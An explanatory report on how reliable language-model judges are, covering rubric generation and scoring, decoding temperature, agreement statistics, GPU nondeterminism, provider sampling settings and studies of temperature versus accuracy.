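# How reliable language-model judges are: model size, greedy scoring and sampled rubrics

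## How a language model grades text, and how its grades are checked

A language-model judge is a language model used to score or compare pieces of text, most often text from another language model. Developers use judges because many tasks have no answer key. A program can check whether a sum is right or code passes a test, but not whether a summary is coherent or medical advice leaves out something the patient needed to know. People can judge these things, but slowly and at some cost. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words an output shares with a reference text, and their scores correlate only weakly with human ratings of open-ended writing.

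Grading text with language models took its present form in 2023. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, gave GPT-4 a task description and a criterion such as coherence, had it write its own evaluation steps, and then had it fill in a form with a score from 1 to 5. On a set of news summaries, these scores had a rank correlation of 0.514 with human ratings, compared with about 0.2 for the ROUGE measures and 0.474 for the best earlier evaluator, a model trained for the purpose. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, tested judges on chatbot answers. They wrote 80 multi-turn questions (MT-Bench), collected human votes on pairs of answers, and found that GPT-4 picked the same answer as the human more than 80% of the time, about as often as two humans agreed with each other. That result did much to make language-model judges accepted,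 but it is a raw percentage of agreement and needs to be interpreted with some care.

Zheng and colleagues used both of the main judging formats. In pairwise judging, the judge is given two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In pointwise judging, it is given one answer and scores it. Pairwise judging picks up small differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems compared. Pointwise judging scales easily, but it can miss small differences, and its absolute scores tend to shift when someone swaps the judge for another model. In either format, the prompt may include a reference answer, which can greatly reduce errors. On ten mathematics questions, each shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials without a reference and in 3 of 20 with one.

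Benchmarks are the most visible use of language-model judges today. For HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 grading criteria for 5,000 dialogues, and a GPT-4 judge checks answers against them, according to a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*. *PanCanBench* (2026) applies the same method to questions about pancreatic cancer. Judges also supply rewards in reinforcement learning, where training adjusts a model so that its outputs earn a higher number. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes this as the substitute for an automatic checker on open-ended tasks. In safety work, judges rate outputs for harm. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, found that researchers usually justify this by arguing that manual red teaming (deliberate attempts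 to draw harmful output from a model) cannot keep up with the scale of the work. A grading error in a benchmark misstates one model's result, whereas the same error in a reward pushes the model towards whatever earns the mistaken points.

### Writing the rubric, then applying it

A rubric is a list of criteria, often with weights, against which a judge scores a response. Without one, a judge told only to "rate this answer" has to determine what counts as good. Chen and colleagues sort rubrics by how finely they divide the grading, from a single overall verdict, to separate scores for dimensions such as fluency, to atomic criteria that are each answered yes or no. Most of the systems discussed here use atomic criteria.

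Physicians are expensive, so many developers have a language model write the rubric too. That model is the rubric generator, and it may or may not be the same model as the judge. The result is a pipeline with two stages. First the generator reads the question and writes a rubric. Then the judge reads the question, the response and the rubric, and gives its verdict. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OpenRubrics*, state the pairwise version formally. For a question $x$ and answers $y^A$ and $y^B$, the generator $g$ supplies $\hat{R}(x) = g(x)$, fresh or from a cache, and the judge returns

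$$\hat{l} = \arg\max_{k} \; p(k \mid x, y^A, y^B, \hat{R}(x)),$$

where $k$ runs over the two labels "A is better" and "B is better". The judge's step takes the most probable label. The rubric, by contrast, is one text out of the many that the same generator and prompt could have produced, in other words one rubric draw, and everything in the second stage depends on it.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a pointwise version for training. For each of roughly 40,000 medical and scientific questions, a generator with access to a reference answer wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 items and labelled each item Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. The researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively, and used a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, as the judge.

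An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose the question is "Why is the sky blue?" and the answer is: "Sunlight is a mixture of colours. Air scatters the short blue wavelengths far more than the long red ones, so blue light reaches the eye from all over the sky." The generator has written four criteria, and the judge has checked the answer against each one.

| Criterion | Points | Judge's verdict |
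|---|---|---|
| Explains that air scatters short wavelengths more than long ones | 5 | met |
| States that sunlight contains all the visible colours | 3 | met |
| Explains why the sky is not violet, although violet light scatters even more | 2 | not met |
| Claims that the sky reflects the colour of the sea | −4 | not met |

Under the HealthBench rule, the score is the sum of the points for the criteria met, divided by the total of all positive points. In this example, it is (5 + 3) / (5 + 3 + 2) = 0.80. The second verdict was close, because "a mixture of colours" is not quite "all the visible colours". Had the judge marked that one criterion as not met, the score would have dropped by 0.30, to 0.50. Another sampled rubric might not have included the criterion.

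The rule for adding up matters as well. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a formula that also gives credit for each fault avoided:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|},$$

with $g_k = 1$ when criterion $k$ holds and 0 when it does not. The same four verdicts now give (8 + 4) / 14 = 0.86. An empty answer, which makes no false claim about the sea, earns 4 / 14 = 0.29 under this formula and nothing under the HealthBench rule.

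Papers can compute the final score for the same benchmark differently. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) averages the HealthBench scores over all conversations and then limits the mean to between 0 and 1, whereas *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) limits each response's score to that range before averaging. A model that scores −0.4 on one conversation and 0.8 on another gets 0.2 by the first method and 0.4 by the second.

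Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and letting it combine the criteria into one rating from 1 to 10. Models trained on that rating did somewhat better overall than models trained on the explicit sum, but nobody can trace a rating of 7 back to the criteria that produced it.

### From probabilities to a verdict

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model computes a raw score $z_i$, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that sum to one:

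$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Here $T$ is the temperature. A value close to zero concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, while a very large value makes all tokens nearly equally likely (*BEAVER*, 2025).

Suppose the judge's logits for the doubtful second criterion are 2.0 for "met" and 1.0 for "not met", and every other token has negligible probability. At $T = 1$ the probability of "met" is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 0.73. It rises to 0.88 at $T = 0.5$ and falls to 0.62 at $T = 2$.

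The verdict then depends on the decoding rule. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the verdict is "met" and the answer scores 0.80. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. At $T = 1$, with the other three verdicts held fixed, about 73 calls in 100 would return 0.80 and the other 27 would return 0.50. This split is a property of the model on this input, and greedy decoding hides it without changing it.

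Sampling at a low temperature can still give different results from greedy decoding. The relative probability of two tokens depends on the gap between their logits divided by $T$, so at a temperature of 0.1, two tokens whose logits differ by only 0.1 still split 73 to 27. A low temperature therefore removes most of the randomness when one token is clearly ahead, but not when the top tokens are nearly tied. At $T = 0$ the formula would divide by zero, so software generally treats that setting as an instruction to decode greedily.

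Most judges produce more than one token. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes how the model picks a token, appends it to the text, recomputes its scores on the longer text and picks again until it stops. Before each pick, some set-ups discard all but the $k$ most probable tokens (top-$k$ sampling), or all but the smallest group whose probabilities add up to some share $p$ (top-$p$). When a judge writes an explanation before its verdict, a different word early on changes the probabilities of everything after it, including the verdict. In theory, greedy decoding removes this source of variation and makes the judge a fixed function of its prompt.

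### Repeatability and validity

A judge can have high repeatability, meaning that it consistently gives the same score to the same input under the same settings, and still have the worst possible position bias, the tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) explains this with an imaginary judge that compares two answers and always picks the first, whatever they contain. Its repeatability is perfect because it gives the same verdict every time it grades the same pair, but its verdicts carry no information about the answers.

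Language-model judges can favour an answer because of its position. Zheng and colleagues built pairs of very similar answers by calling GPT-3.5 twice on each question, then showed each pair to the judge in both orders. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, favoured the first answer in 75% of cases and preferred the same answer in both orders only 23.8% of the time. GPT-4 did so 65% of the time. The test is hard because the answers are so similar, and people would sometimes fail it too. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%, but the researchers kept the plain prompt, partly because more consistent verdicts are not necessarily more accurate.

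A reliable score can still lack validity, which is how far it reflects the quality it is meant to measure. Chehbouni and colleagues take this distinction from measurement theory in the social sciences. Random error, which scatters repeated measurements, is a problem of reliability, while systematic error, which shifts them all in the same direction, is a problem of validity. Averaging over many calls reduces only random error. The field uses these terms loosely. For example, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) counts agreement with human labels as one component of "reliability", although in the terms used here it is evidence of validity.

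*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tests a judge's validity in two ways. A valid judge must keep its verdict when an edit leaves the relevant quality unchanged, and must change it when a minimal edit alters that quality. For example, the answer about the sky should lose no points for more formal wording, but should lose most of them if the words "blue" and "red" are swapped. A judge that always gives the same verdict passes the first test but fails the second. Human annotators decided which way each edit should move the verdict. Across seven judges and four domains, the study measured an invariance of 0.945 on the first test and a responsiveness of 0.319 on the second. The judges mostly noticed edits that made a claim broader but largely missed edits that made a claim more committed.

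Researchers more commonly check validity by comparing the judge with human labels, known answers or test results. Human labels are a less reliable standard than they appear. Chehbouni and colleagues examined how papers used SummEval, a popular collection of human-rated summaries. The original annotators rated five summaries side by side on a scale of 1 to 5. Later studies of judges showed summaries one at a time or in pairs, used scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and in one case defined fluency in terms of "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. A correlation between human and judge scores produced under such different instructions is hard to interpret, whether it is high or low.

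### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of items on which the verdict changes when nothing relevant has changed. It measures repeatability when the experimenter only reruns the judge, and position bias when the experimenter swaps the order of the two answers. After a swap, a flip is counted when the judge picks a different answer, even if it returns the same letter. A judge that always picks the first answer returns "A" both times but picks a different answer after the swap, so its position flip rate is 100%.

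Against human labels, the obvious counterpart is raw agreement, the percentage of items on which judge and human give the same verdict. Its weakness is that two raters will agree on many items by luck, particularly when one verdict is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned verdicts at random in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance.

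Suppose a human and a judge each mark the same 100 answers against one criterion.

| | Judge: met | Judge: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: met | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| Human: not met | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 80 + 5 = 85 answers, so $p_o = 0.85$. By chance, both would choose "met" in 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.765 of cases and "not met" in 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015, which makes $p_e = 0.78$. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) = 0.07 / 0.22, or about 0.32. Most of the raw agreement comes from the 80 answers both passed. The judge failed only 5 of the 15 answers that the human failed.

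A judge that marked every answer as "met" would also agree with this human on 85 of 100 answers, but its kappa would be 0. If both raters had used the two verdicts equally often, $p_e$ would have been 0.50, and the same raw agreement of 85% would have given a kappa of 0.70. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives a more extreme case. When both raters use one label 95% of the time, they would agree on 90.5% of items by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance. Norman and colleagues found raw agreement well above kappa for all 21 judges they tested.

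Kappa compares two raters and, in its basic form, treats every disagreement as equally bad. Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible. It takes any number of raters, tolerates missing ratings, and works from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the average observed distance between two ratings of the same item and $D_e$ is the average distance between two ratings drawn at random from the whole pool. The analyst chooses the distance to suit the scale. For plain categories it is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, and on the table above alpha then lands within a hundredth of kappa. For numerical scores it is usually the squared difference, so that 3.0 against 4.5 counts as 2.25. For ranked categories it grows with the number of ratings that lie between the two, which lets "A is better" against "tie" count as a smaller disagreement than "A is better" against "B is better".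 Haldar and Hockenmaier cite 0.8 as the commonly accepted threshold for good agreement.

Alpha can also measure repeatability. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran each judge three times with the same prompt and settings and treated the three runs as three raters. If a judge gives every text the same verdict in every run, $D_o$ and $D_e$ are both zero and alpha is undefined, so a report of perfect repeatability for that judge must rely on the raw percentage of agreement or on a convention for alpha's value.

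For scores on a scale, many studies ask only whether judge and human put the answers in the same order. Spearman's rank correlation replaces each score by its rank and, when there are no ties, equals

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

with $d_i$ the difference between the two ranks of item $i$ and $n$ the number of items. Kendall's tau instead takes the pairs of items that both raters order the same way, subtracts the pairs they order oppositely, and divides by the number of pairs. Both run from −1 to 1. A judge that scores every answer exactly two points too low has a perfect rank correlation with the human, which is harmless in a contest between systems and serious wherever a fixed pass mark applies. Ties cause trouble too. In the G-Eval experiments, whole-number scores tied so often that they gave a higher tau than finer-grained scores from the same model, and Liu and colleagues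 warned against reading that as better judging.

The intraclass correlation is the usual measure of repeatability for continuous scores. In its simplest form it is the share of the total variance that comes from real differences between the items:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}.$$

The first variance measures how far apart the answers' average scores are, and the second measures how much one answer's score varies between calls. If the averages have a standard deviation of 0.20 and repeated calls on one answer have a standard deviation of 0.10, the intraclass correlation is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01) = 0.80. If the same judge, with the same noise, grades answers whose averages have a standard deviation of only 0.05, the correlation drops to 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.01) = 0.20. An intraclass correlation therefore depends on the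 set of answers as well as the judge, and one measured on answers of very mixed quality is a poor guide to how the judge will do on two systems that are nearly level.

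## Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same score twice

Greedy decoding should make a judge give the same score whenever it sees the same prompt, so many researchers set the temperature to zero. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (November 2026), a study of numerical scores, did this for every judge to minimise sampling variability. The setting removes most of the variation, but not all of it. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had one judge score 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of the five scores, averaged over the responses, was 1.01 at a temperature of 1.0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.07 at 0, where it should have been exactly zero because the model and prompts were the same.

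### How rounding can change a verdict

Language models calculate with floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of significant digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. Take 1000 + 4 + 4 with three significant digits. From left to right, 1000 + 4 is 1004, which rounds to 1000, and adding the second 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 is 1008, which rounds to 1010. Real hardware keeps more digits, but a model adds thousands of products for each intermediate value, so small differences are common. Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) is the main account of the problem. In one of its demonstrations, adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different results.

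Rounding alone does not explain why repeated calls differ, because adding the same numbers in the same order always produces the same rounding errors. Thinking Machines Lab found that the calculations behind a language model's output normally do not depend on the order in which the cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish their parallel additions. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave the same result every time. Some other programs do combine additions in the order the cores finish, and this is a common explanation for why repeated calls differ.

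The order of addition depends on how many requests the server handles at once. A server collects requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch and runs them through the model together. With a large batch, there is enough work for each GPU core to take whole sums and add the terms from first to last. With a small batch, some cores would otherwise sit idle, so the software splits each long sum into pieces, gives the pieces to different cores and then adds the partial results. Both methods are mathematically correct, but they round differently. Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated this by multiplying one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a larger table. The two results for that row differed, though mathematically they should have been the same.

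The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service. The server would return the same outputs if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but each user controls only their own request. Caching has a similar effect, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), an article about the open-source serving software SGLang. A cache stores the calculations for a prompt's opening and reuses them for later prompts that begin the same way, which can change how the software divides up the remaining sums. Judge prompts often share a long opening because the instructions stay the same for each answer.

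These differences are tiny and usually harmless. In the earlier example about the sky, the judge's logit for "met" was 1.0 above its logit for "not met", and rounding would almost never reverse a gap of that size. Suppose instead that the logits are 1.502 for "met" and 1.500 for "not met", and that rounding swaps them on the next call. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "met" moves from 50.05% to 49.95%, which barely affects sampled scoring. But greedy decoding always picks the verdict with the larger logit, so the verdict changes from "met" to "not met" and the answer's score drops from 0.80 to 0.50.

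A near-tie early in a judge's explanation can also change everything that follows. Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The larger group must have split many more times after that, because the most common text appeared only 78 times.

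Both birthplaces are correct. Two explanations from a judge can likewise differ in wording and still end in the same verdict, so the number of different texts overstates how often scores change. A judge that returns only a number has far fewer tokens at which its output can diverge, but if its two most probable numbers are nearly tied, a flip between them changes the score.

### The cost of identical outputs

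Anyone who runs a judge on their own hardware can remove this source of variation. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the GPU programs, called kernels, for the three operations that involve long sums: a normalisation step, matrix multiplication, and attention, in which the model combines information from earlier tokens. The new kernels add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For attention, the lab fixed the size of each piece of a sum instead of the number of pieces, so a sum over 1,000 elements is always split into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical.

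The fix makes the model slower. On one GPU, a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 short requests with the standard software. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel cut that to 42 seconds, still about 62% longer than the standard version. LMSYS built the method into SGLang and measured an average slowdown of 34% with the two faster of its three attention programs. The two groups used different workloads, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

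LMSYS also tested whether deterministic mode produced identical outputs. In 50 trials with Qwen3-8B, the researchers varied the batch size, mixed short and long prompts, and mixed prompts cut from the same long text at different lengths. Most prompts produced between 2 and 5 distinct outputs in normal mode, and one produced 18, but every prompt produced exactly one in deterministic mode. As of September 2025, the mode did not support mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token and include many of the largest open-weight models. LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and for work that others need to reproduce.

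SGLang's deterministic mode also accepts a seed, a number that fixes the outcome of the random draws. The same prompt with the same seed then gives the same output even at a temperature above zero, so repeatable scoring does not require greedy decoding. A different seed may still give a different verdict. Even with deterministic kernels, a different GPU or software version may round differently, so a second laboratory could get different scores from the same judge.

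### Repeated grading through commercial APIs

Most evaluators call their judges through a company's API, where they cannot choose the kernels or see the batch size. They can only find out how stable a judge's scores are by repeating the call.

Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined *aisev*, the open-source code that Japan's AI Safety Institute uses for safety evaluations. The code called its pass/fail judge without setting a temperature or a seed, and the provider applied its default temperature of 1.0 without notice. Over 20 identical runs, verdicts on items near the pass mark disagreed up to about 50% of the time, which is as unstable as a pass/fail verdict can be. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which tests two OpenAI models as judges, also gives 1.0 as the default for OpenAI's API and uses it in the main experiment because it reflects real-world usage.

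Setting the temperature to zero reduced verdict flips in Tamba's tests but did not remove them. Tamba made 690 calls across two providers, three model sizes and five sampling configurations. Even with top-k sampling at $k = 1$, which forces greedy decoding, 1 or 2 of 7 borderline items did not get the same verdict every time. Sampling cannot explain these flips because there was only one token to choose from, so the model's probabilities must have changed between calls. Batching is the most likely cause, although a provider could also have moved requests between machines.

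Seven items are too few to estimate how common such flips are, because 2 in 7 is compatible with a true share from about 4% to 71%. Tamba's figure also applies only to borderline items, where near-ties are most likely. If one item in twenty in a full test were borderline and two in seven of those flipped, about 1.4% of all verdicts would be unstable. That would hardly change an average score, but it could matter a great deal if a model must pass every item to be released or if its total is close to a threshold. Tamba recommends that evaluation software report, alongside the scores, how often the judge gives different verdicts on the same item.

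*Same Input, Different Scores* (Lau, 2026) used ordinary material instead of borderline cases. The questions came from real users of a company's internal chatbot, which searches the company's documents before it answers. Five judges (OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5) scored each answer from 0 to 1 for relevance, accuracy and completeness, and wrote their reasoning before each score. Lau ran every judge ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at temperature 1.

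Completeness scores varied the most, and relevance scores varied the least for most of the judges. One likely reason completeness varied so much is that the prompt's only criterion was whether the answer was "a complete response to the question". The prompt didn't list what a complete answer should contain, so the judge had to decide that afresh on each call.

Lowering the temperature helped some judges much more than others. Gemini's scores became almost perfectly repeatable, and those of the two GPT models became clearly steadier. The two Claude models barely improved. Haiku's completeness scores even varied slightly more at temperature 0 than at 1, though with ten runs per setting that difference could easily be chance. The lack of improvement is harder to attribute to chance because it appeared in both Claude models. Lau suggests that it may reflect differences in how the companies' systems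 decode text. Average scores stayed about the same at both temperatures for all five judges.

A low average spread can also hide a few very unstable items. At temperature 1, Gemini gave most answers an accuracy score of 1 on every run, but on a few questions it switched between 0 and 1, the two ends of the scale.

Some of the variation in Lau's data may not come from the judges' assessments. The judges sometimes departed from the required output format, and the software that extracted the scores then returned wrong or invalid numbers. Lau also had no human ratings to compare against, so the study measures repeatability and does not show which judge was right. The judges also disagreed with one another, which greedy decoding does not fix. When the chatbot explained that it could not provide a diagram a user had asked for, Gemini scored the answer 1 for completeness because the answer explained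 the limitation fully, while GPT-4o gave it 0.5 because the answer suggested no alternatives.

### Judges without a temperature setting

For some of the strongest current models, evaluators can no longer choose greedy decoding. Anthropic began restricting sampling settings in 2025, when it told developers moving to Claude Sonnet 4.5 to set either temperature or top-p, but not both. It removed the choice with Claude Opus 4.7, which launched on 16 April 2026 according to AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7* page. Anthropic's *migration guide* explains that this model and later ones, including Claude Opus 5, return an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value. Claude Sonnet 5 does the same. For Anthropic's newest models, the *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out all three settings. Anthropic also notes that a temperature of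 zero "never guaranteed identical outputs" on its earlier models.

OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to models from many companies, ignores the three settings for Claude Opus 4.7, according to its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*. Its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes the same behaviour for Claude Sonnet 5. A script that requests temperature zero through OpenRouter runs normally while the judge samples at its default setting, so no error message alerts the evaluator to the problem. When a paper reports that its judges ran at temperature zero, the researchers requested that setting, but the judges may not have used it.

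Anthropic's newer models also write reasoning, which Anthropic calls thinking, before they answer. This adds many tokens at which two calls can diverge before the judge reaches its verdict. On the latest models, developers cannot turn thinking off and can only choose an effort level, which controls how much the model thinks.

| Model | Can the developer turn thinking off? | Default effort |
|---|---|---|
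| Claude Sonnet 5 | Yes | High |
| Claude Opus 5 | Yes, at high effort or below | High |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | Medium |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | No | High |

Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes effort as a control for depth of thinking, speed and cost, not as a way to make outputs more repeatable. Default effort levels differ between models, which can cause the same kind of mistake that Tamba found in the Japanese code. If an evaluator leaves effort unset and replaces Opus 5 with Opus 5.5 as the judge, effort drops from high to medium without an error message. Anthropic warns that the opposite change, when moving from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2, "shows up only as different cost, latency, and results".

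An evaluator who uses one of these models can still hold the model version, prompt and effort level constant. Most of these models also support structured outputs, which force the answer into a set format and should prevent the extraction errors that Lau ran into. The verdict can vary even then, so the evaluator has to call the judge several times and report the spread.

A study can keep using an older judge that still accepts a temperature only while the provider offers it, and changing judges partway through can make it unclear whether differences in scores come from the models or the judge. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Spörer, 2026) compared twenty models on questions about company annual reports. Claude Opus 4.6 graded sixteen of them, and Claude Opus 4.8 graded the last four with identical instructions. On questions where the search step had failed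 to find all the necessary text, the last four scored 20% to 29%, compared with 12% to 13% for the two Claude models tested and 6.6% for Grok 4. Spörer thinks the four were mainly better at using incomplete information, but acknowledges that the change of judge may have contributed and that the data cannot separate the two effects.

If evaluators run an open-weight judge on their own hardware, no provider can withdraw the model or its settings. With deterministic kernels, the judge can also return exactly the same score each time, but it runs more slowly, and evaluators can only use models that the software supports.

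## Greedy scores, sampled scores and votes

A lower temperature makes a judge more repeatable, but not necessarily more accurate. Greedy decoding can even produce a score that the judge gives less often than another when sampled. Suppose a judge grades essays from 1 to 5 and writes a short explanation before each score. For one essay, the explanation can open in three ways.

| Opening of the explanation | Probability at temperature 1 | Score that follows |
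|---|---|---|
| Praises the structure | 0.40 | 5 |
| Objects to thin evidence | 0.35 | 4 |
| Notices a claim without a source | 0.25 | 4 |

Under greedy decoding, the judge praises the structure and returns 5. At a temperature of 1, it returns 4 in 60% of calls, because two openings lead to that score. An evaluator who repeats the greedy call a hundred times will see almost all 5s (rounding may cause an occasional flip) and won't be able to tell that the judge usually gives a 4 at a temperature of 1.

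At temperatures in between, the chance of a 5 rises gradually as the temperature falls. If the opening depends on a single token, that token's probability at temperature $T$ is proportional to $p^{1/T}$, where $p$ is its probability at temperature 1. The chance of a 5 is then 40% at a temperature of 1, 46% at 0.5, 58% at 0.25 and 79% at 0.1. The judge's most common score therefore changes from 4 to 5, although the model and the prompt stay the same. This cannot happen to a judge that returns only a one-token verdict, because dividing every logit by the same number leaves their order unchanged.

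The example doesn't show which score is right. If a careful human would give the essay a 4, greedy decoding is always wrong and a single sampled call is right 60% of the time. If the human would give it a 5, greedy decoding is always right and a sampled call is usually wrong. Experiments are needed to find out which case is more common.

In *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) made an early version of this argument. They used the term "fixed randomness" for a setting that returns the same draw every time without making that draw more trustworthy. They had three small judges, of 7 to 8 billion parameters, pick the best of five answers to each of 55 questions, 100 times at each of five temperatures. They measured repeatability with McDonald's omega, which estimates how much of the variation in repeated ratings comes from one common underlying judgement. At temperature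 zero, omega was 1 for every judge because its outputs were identical.

At temperatures above zero, omega ranged from about 0.4 to 0.8 and followed no common trend. On reading-comprehension questions, raising the temperature from 0.25 to 1.0 lowered omega from 0.77 to 0.64 for Gemma 1.1 7B but raised it from 0.53 to 0.63 for Llama 3 8B. The rise is hard to interpret because omega is designed for numerical scores, and the judges were choosing among the letters A to E, which have no natural order. On a simpler task, in which the same judges marked factual answers as correct or incorrect with the true answer in the prompt, omega was about 0.99.

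### Temperature and accuracy

Li, Sleem and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *The Necessity of Setting Temperature in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They used 350 questions from MT-Bench, each with two answers and a human preference, and 150 harder questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, for which GPT-5.4 supplied the preferences. Two open-weight models, Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma 3 27B, were the main judges. Each judged every question ten times, with different random seeds, at temperatures of 0.01, 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 3.0.

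The researchers tried three formats: a pairwise comparison, separate scores for the two answers, and a comparison with a reference answer in the prompt. They ran each format with and without a brief written explanation before the verdict. Agreement is the share of verdicts that match the reference preference, and consistency is the share of successive repeats that give the same verdict. The table shows the results on the questions with human preferences. Each cell gives the values at temperatures of 0.01, 1.0 and 3.0.

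| Judge | Format | Explanation | Agreement | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Pairwise | No | 0.61, 0.62, 0.59 | 0.98, 0.96, 0.84 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Pairwise | Yes | 0.59, 0.59, 0.53 | 0.94, 0.90, 0.66 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Separate scores | No | 0.54, 0.54, 0.52 | 0.95, 0.87, 0.76 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Separate scores | Yes | 0.54, 0.53, 0.50 | 0.91, 0.82, 0.63 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | With reference | No | 0.58, 0.56, 0.54 | 0.94, 0.89, 0.70 |
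| Qwen3-Next-80B | With reference | Yes | 0.58, 0.57, 0.45 | 0.90, 0.84, 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Pairwise | No | 0.59, 0.59, 0.58 | 1.00, 0.99, 0.93 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Pairwise | Yes | 0.56, 0.56, 0.55 | 0.99, 0.96, 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Separate scores | No | 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 | 0.98, 0.87, 0.74 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Separate scores | Yes | 0.48, 0.48, 0.47 | 0.94, 0.82, 0.63 |
| Gemma 3 27B | With reference | No | 0.57, 0.57, 0.56 | 1.00, 0.98, 0.88 |
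| Gemma 3 27B | With reference | Yes | 0.57, 0.57, 0.55 | 0.96, 0.90, 0.73 |

Between temperatures of 0.01 and 1.0, the range evaluators use, agreement with humans never moved by more than 0.02, while consistency fell by up to 0.12. When Gemma scored answers separately with an explanation, for example, its consistency dropped from 0.94 to 0.82 and its agreement stayed at 0.48. Qwen3-Next was a clear exception on the MMLU-Pro questions. When it scored answers separately without an explanation, its agreement with GPT-5.4 fell from 0.70 to 0.64 over the same range.

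Written explanations made judges less consistent in every format and at every temperature, as one would expect if different openings lead to different verdicts. At a temperature of 0.01, they did not raise agreement with humans in any format. They also made formatting failures more common. When Qwen3-Next gave pairwise verdicts with explanations at a temperature of 3.0, the scoring software could not read 37% of them. Even at 0.01, the software could not read a quarter of its outputs in the same set-up on MMLU-Pro, so a low temperature does not guarantee that a judge follows the required format.

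Li and colleagues also estimated the average effect of a high temperature (1.5 or more), controlling for the model, format and prompt. Depending on the group, it lowered consistency by 0.10 to 0.17 and agreement by only 0.01 to 0.03. The format and the choice of model affected agreement more than temperature did.

The researchers also tested a smaller judge, Llama 3.1 8B, as an extra check. Its verdicts became somewhat more consistent as temperature rose, with a correlation of +0.54, even though its agreement fell and its formatting errors increased. For the other three judges in that comparison, consistency fell almost in a straight line as temperature rose, with correlations between −0.98 and −1.00. The researchers suggest that a model this small is close to guessing, which would explain low consistency but not why consistency rises. If the correlation rests on one average per temperature,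 as the near-perfect values for the other judges suggest, it has only six data points, and chance could easily produce 0.54.

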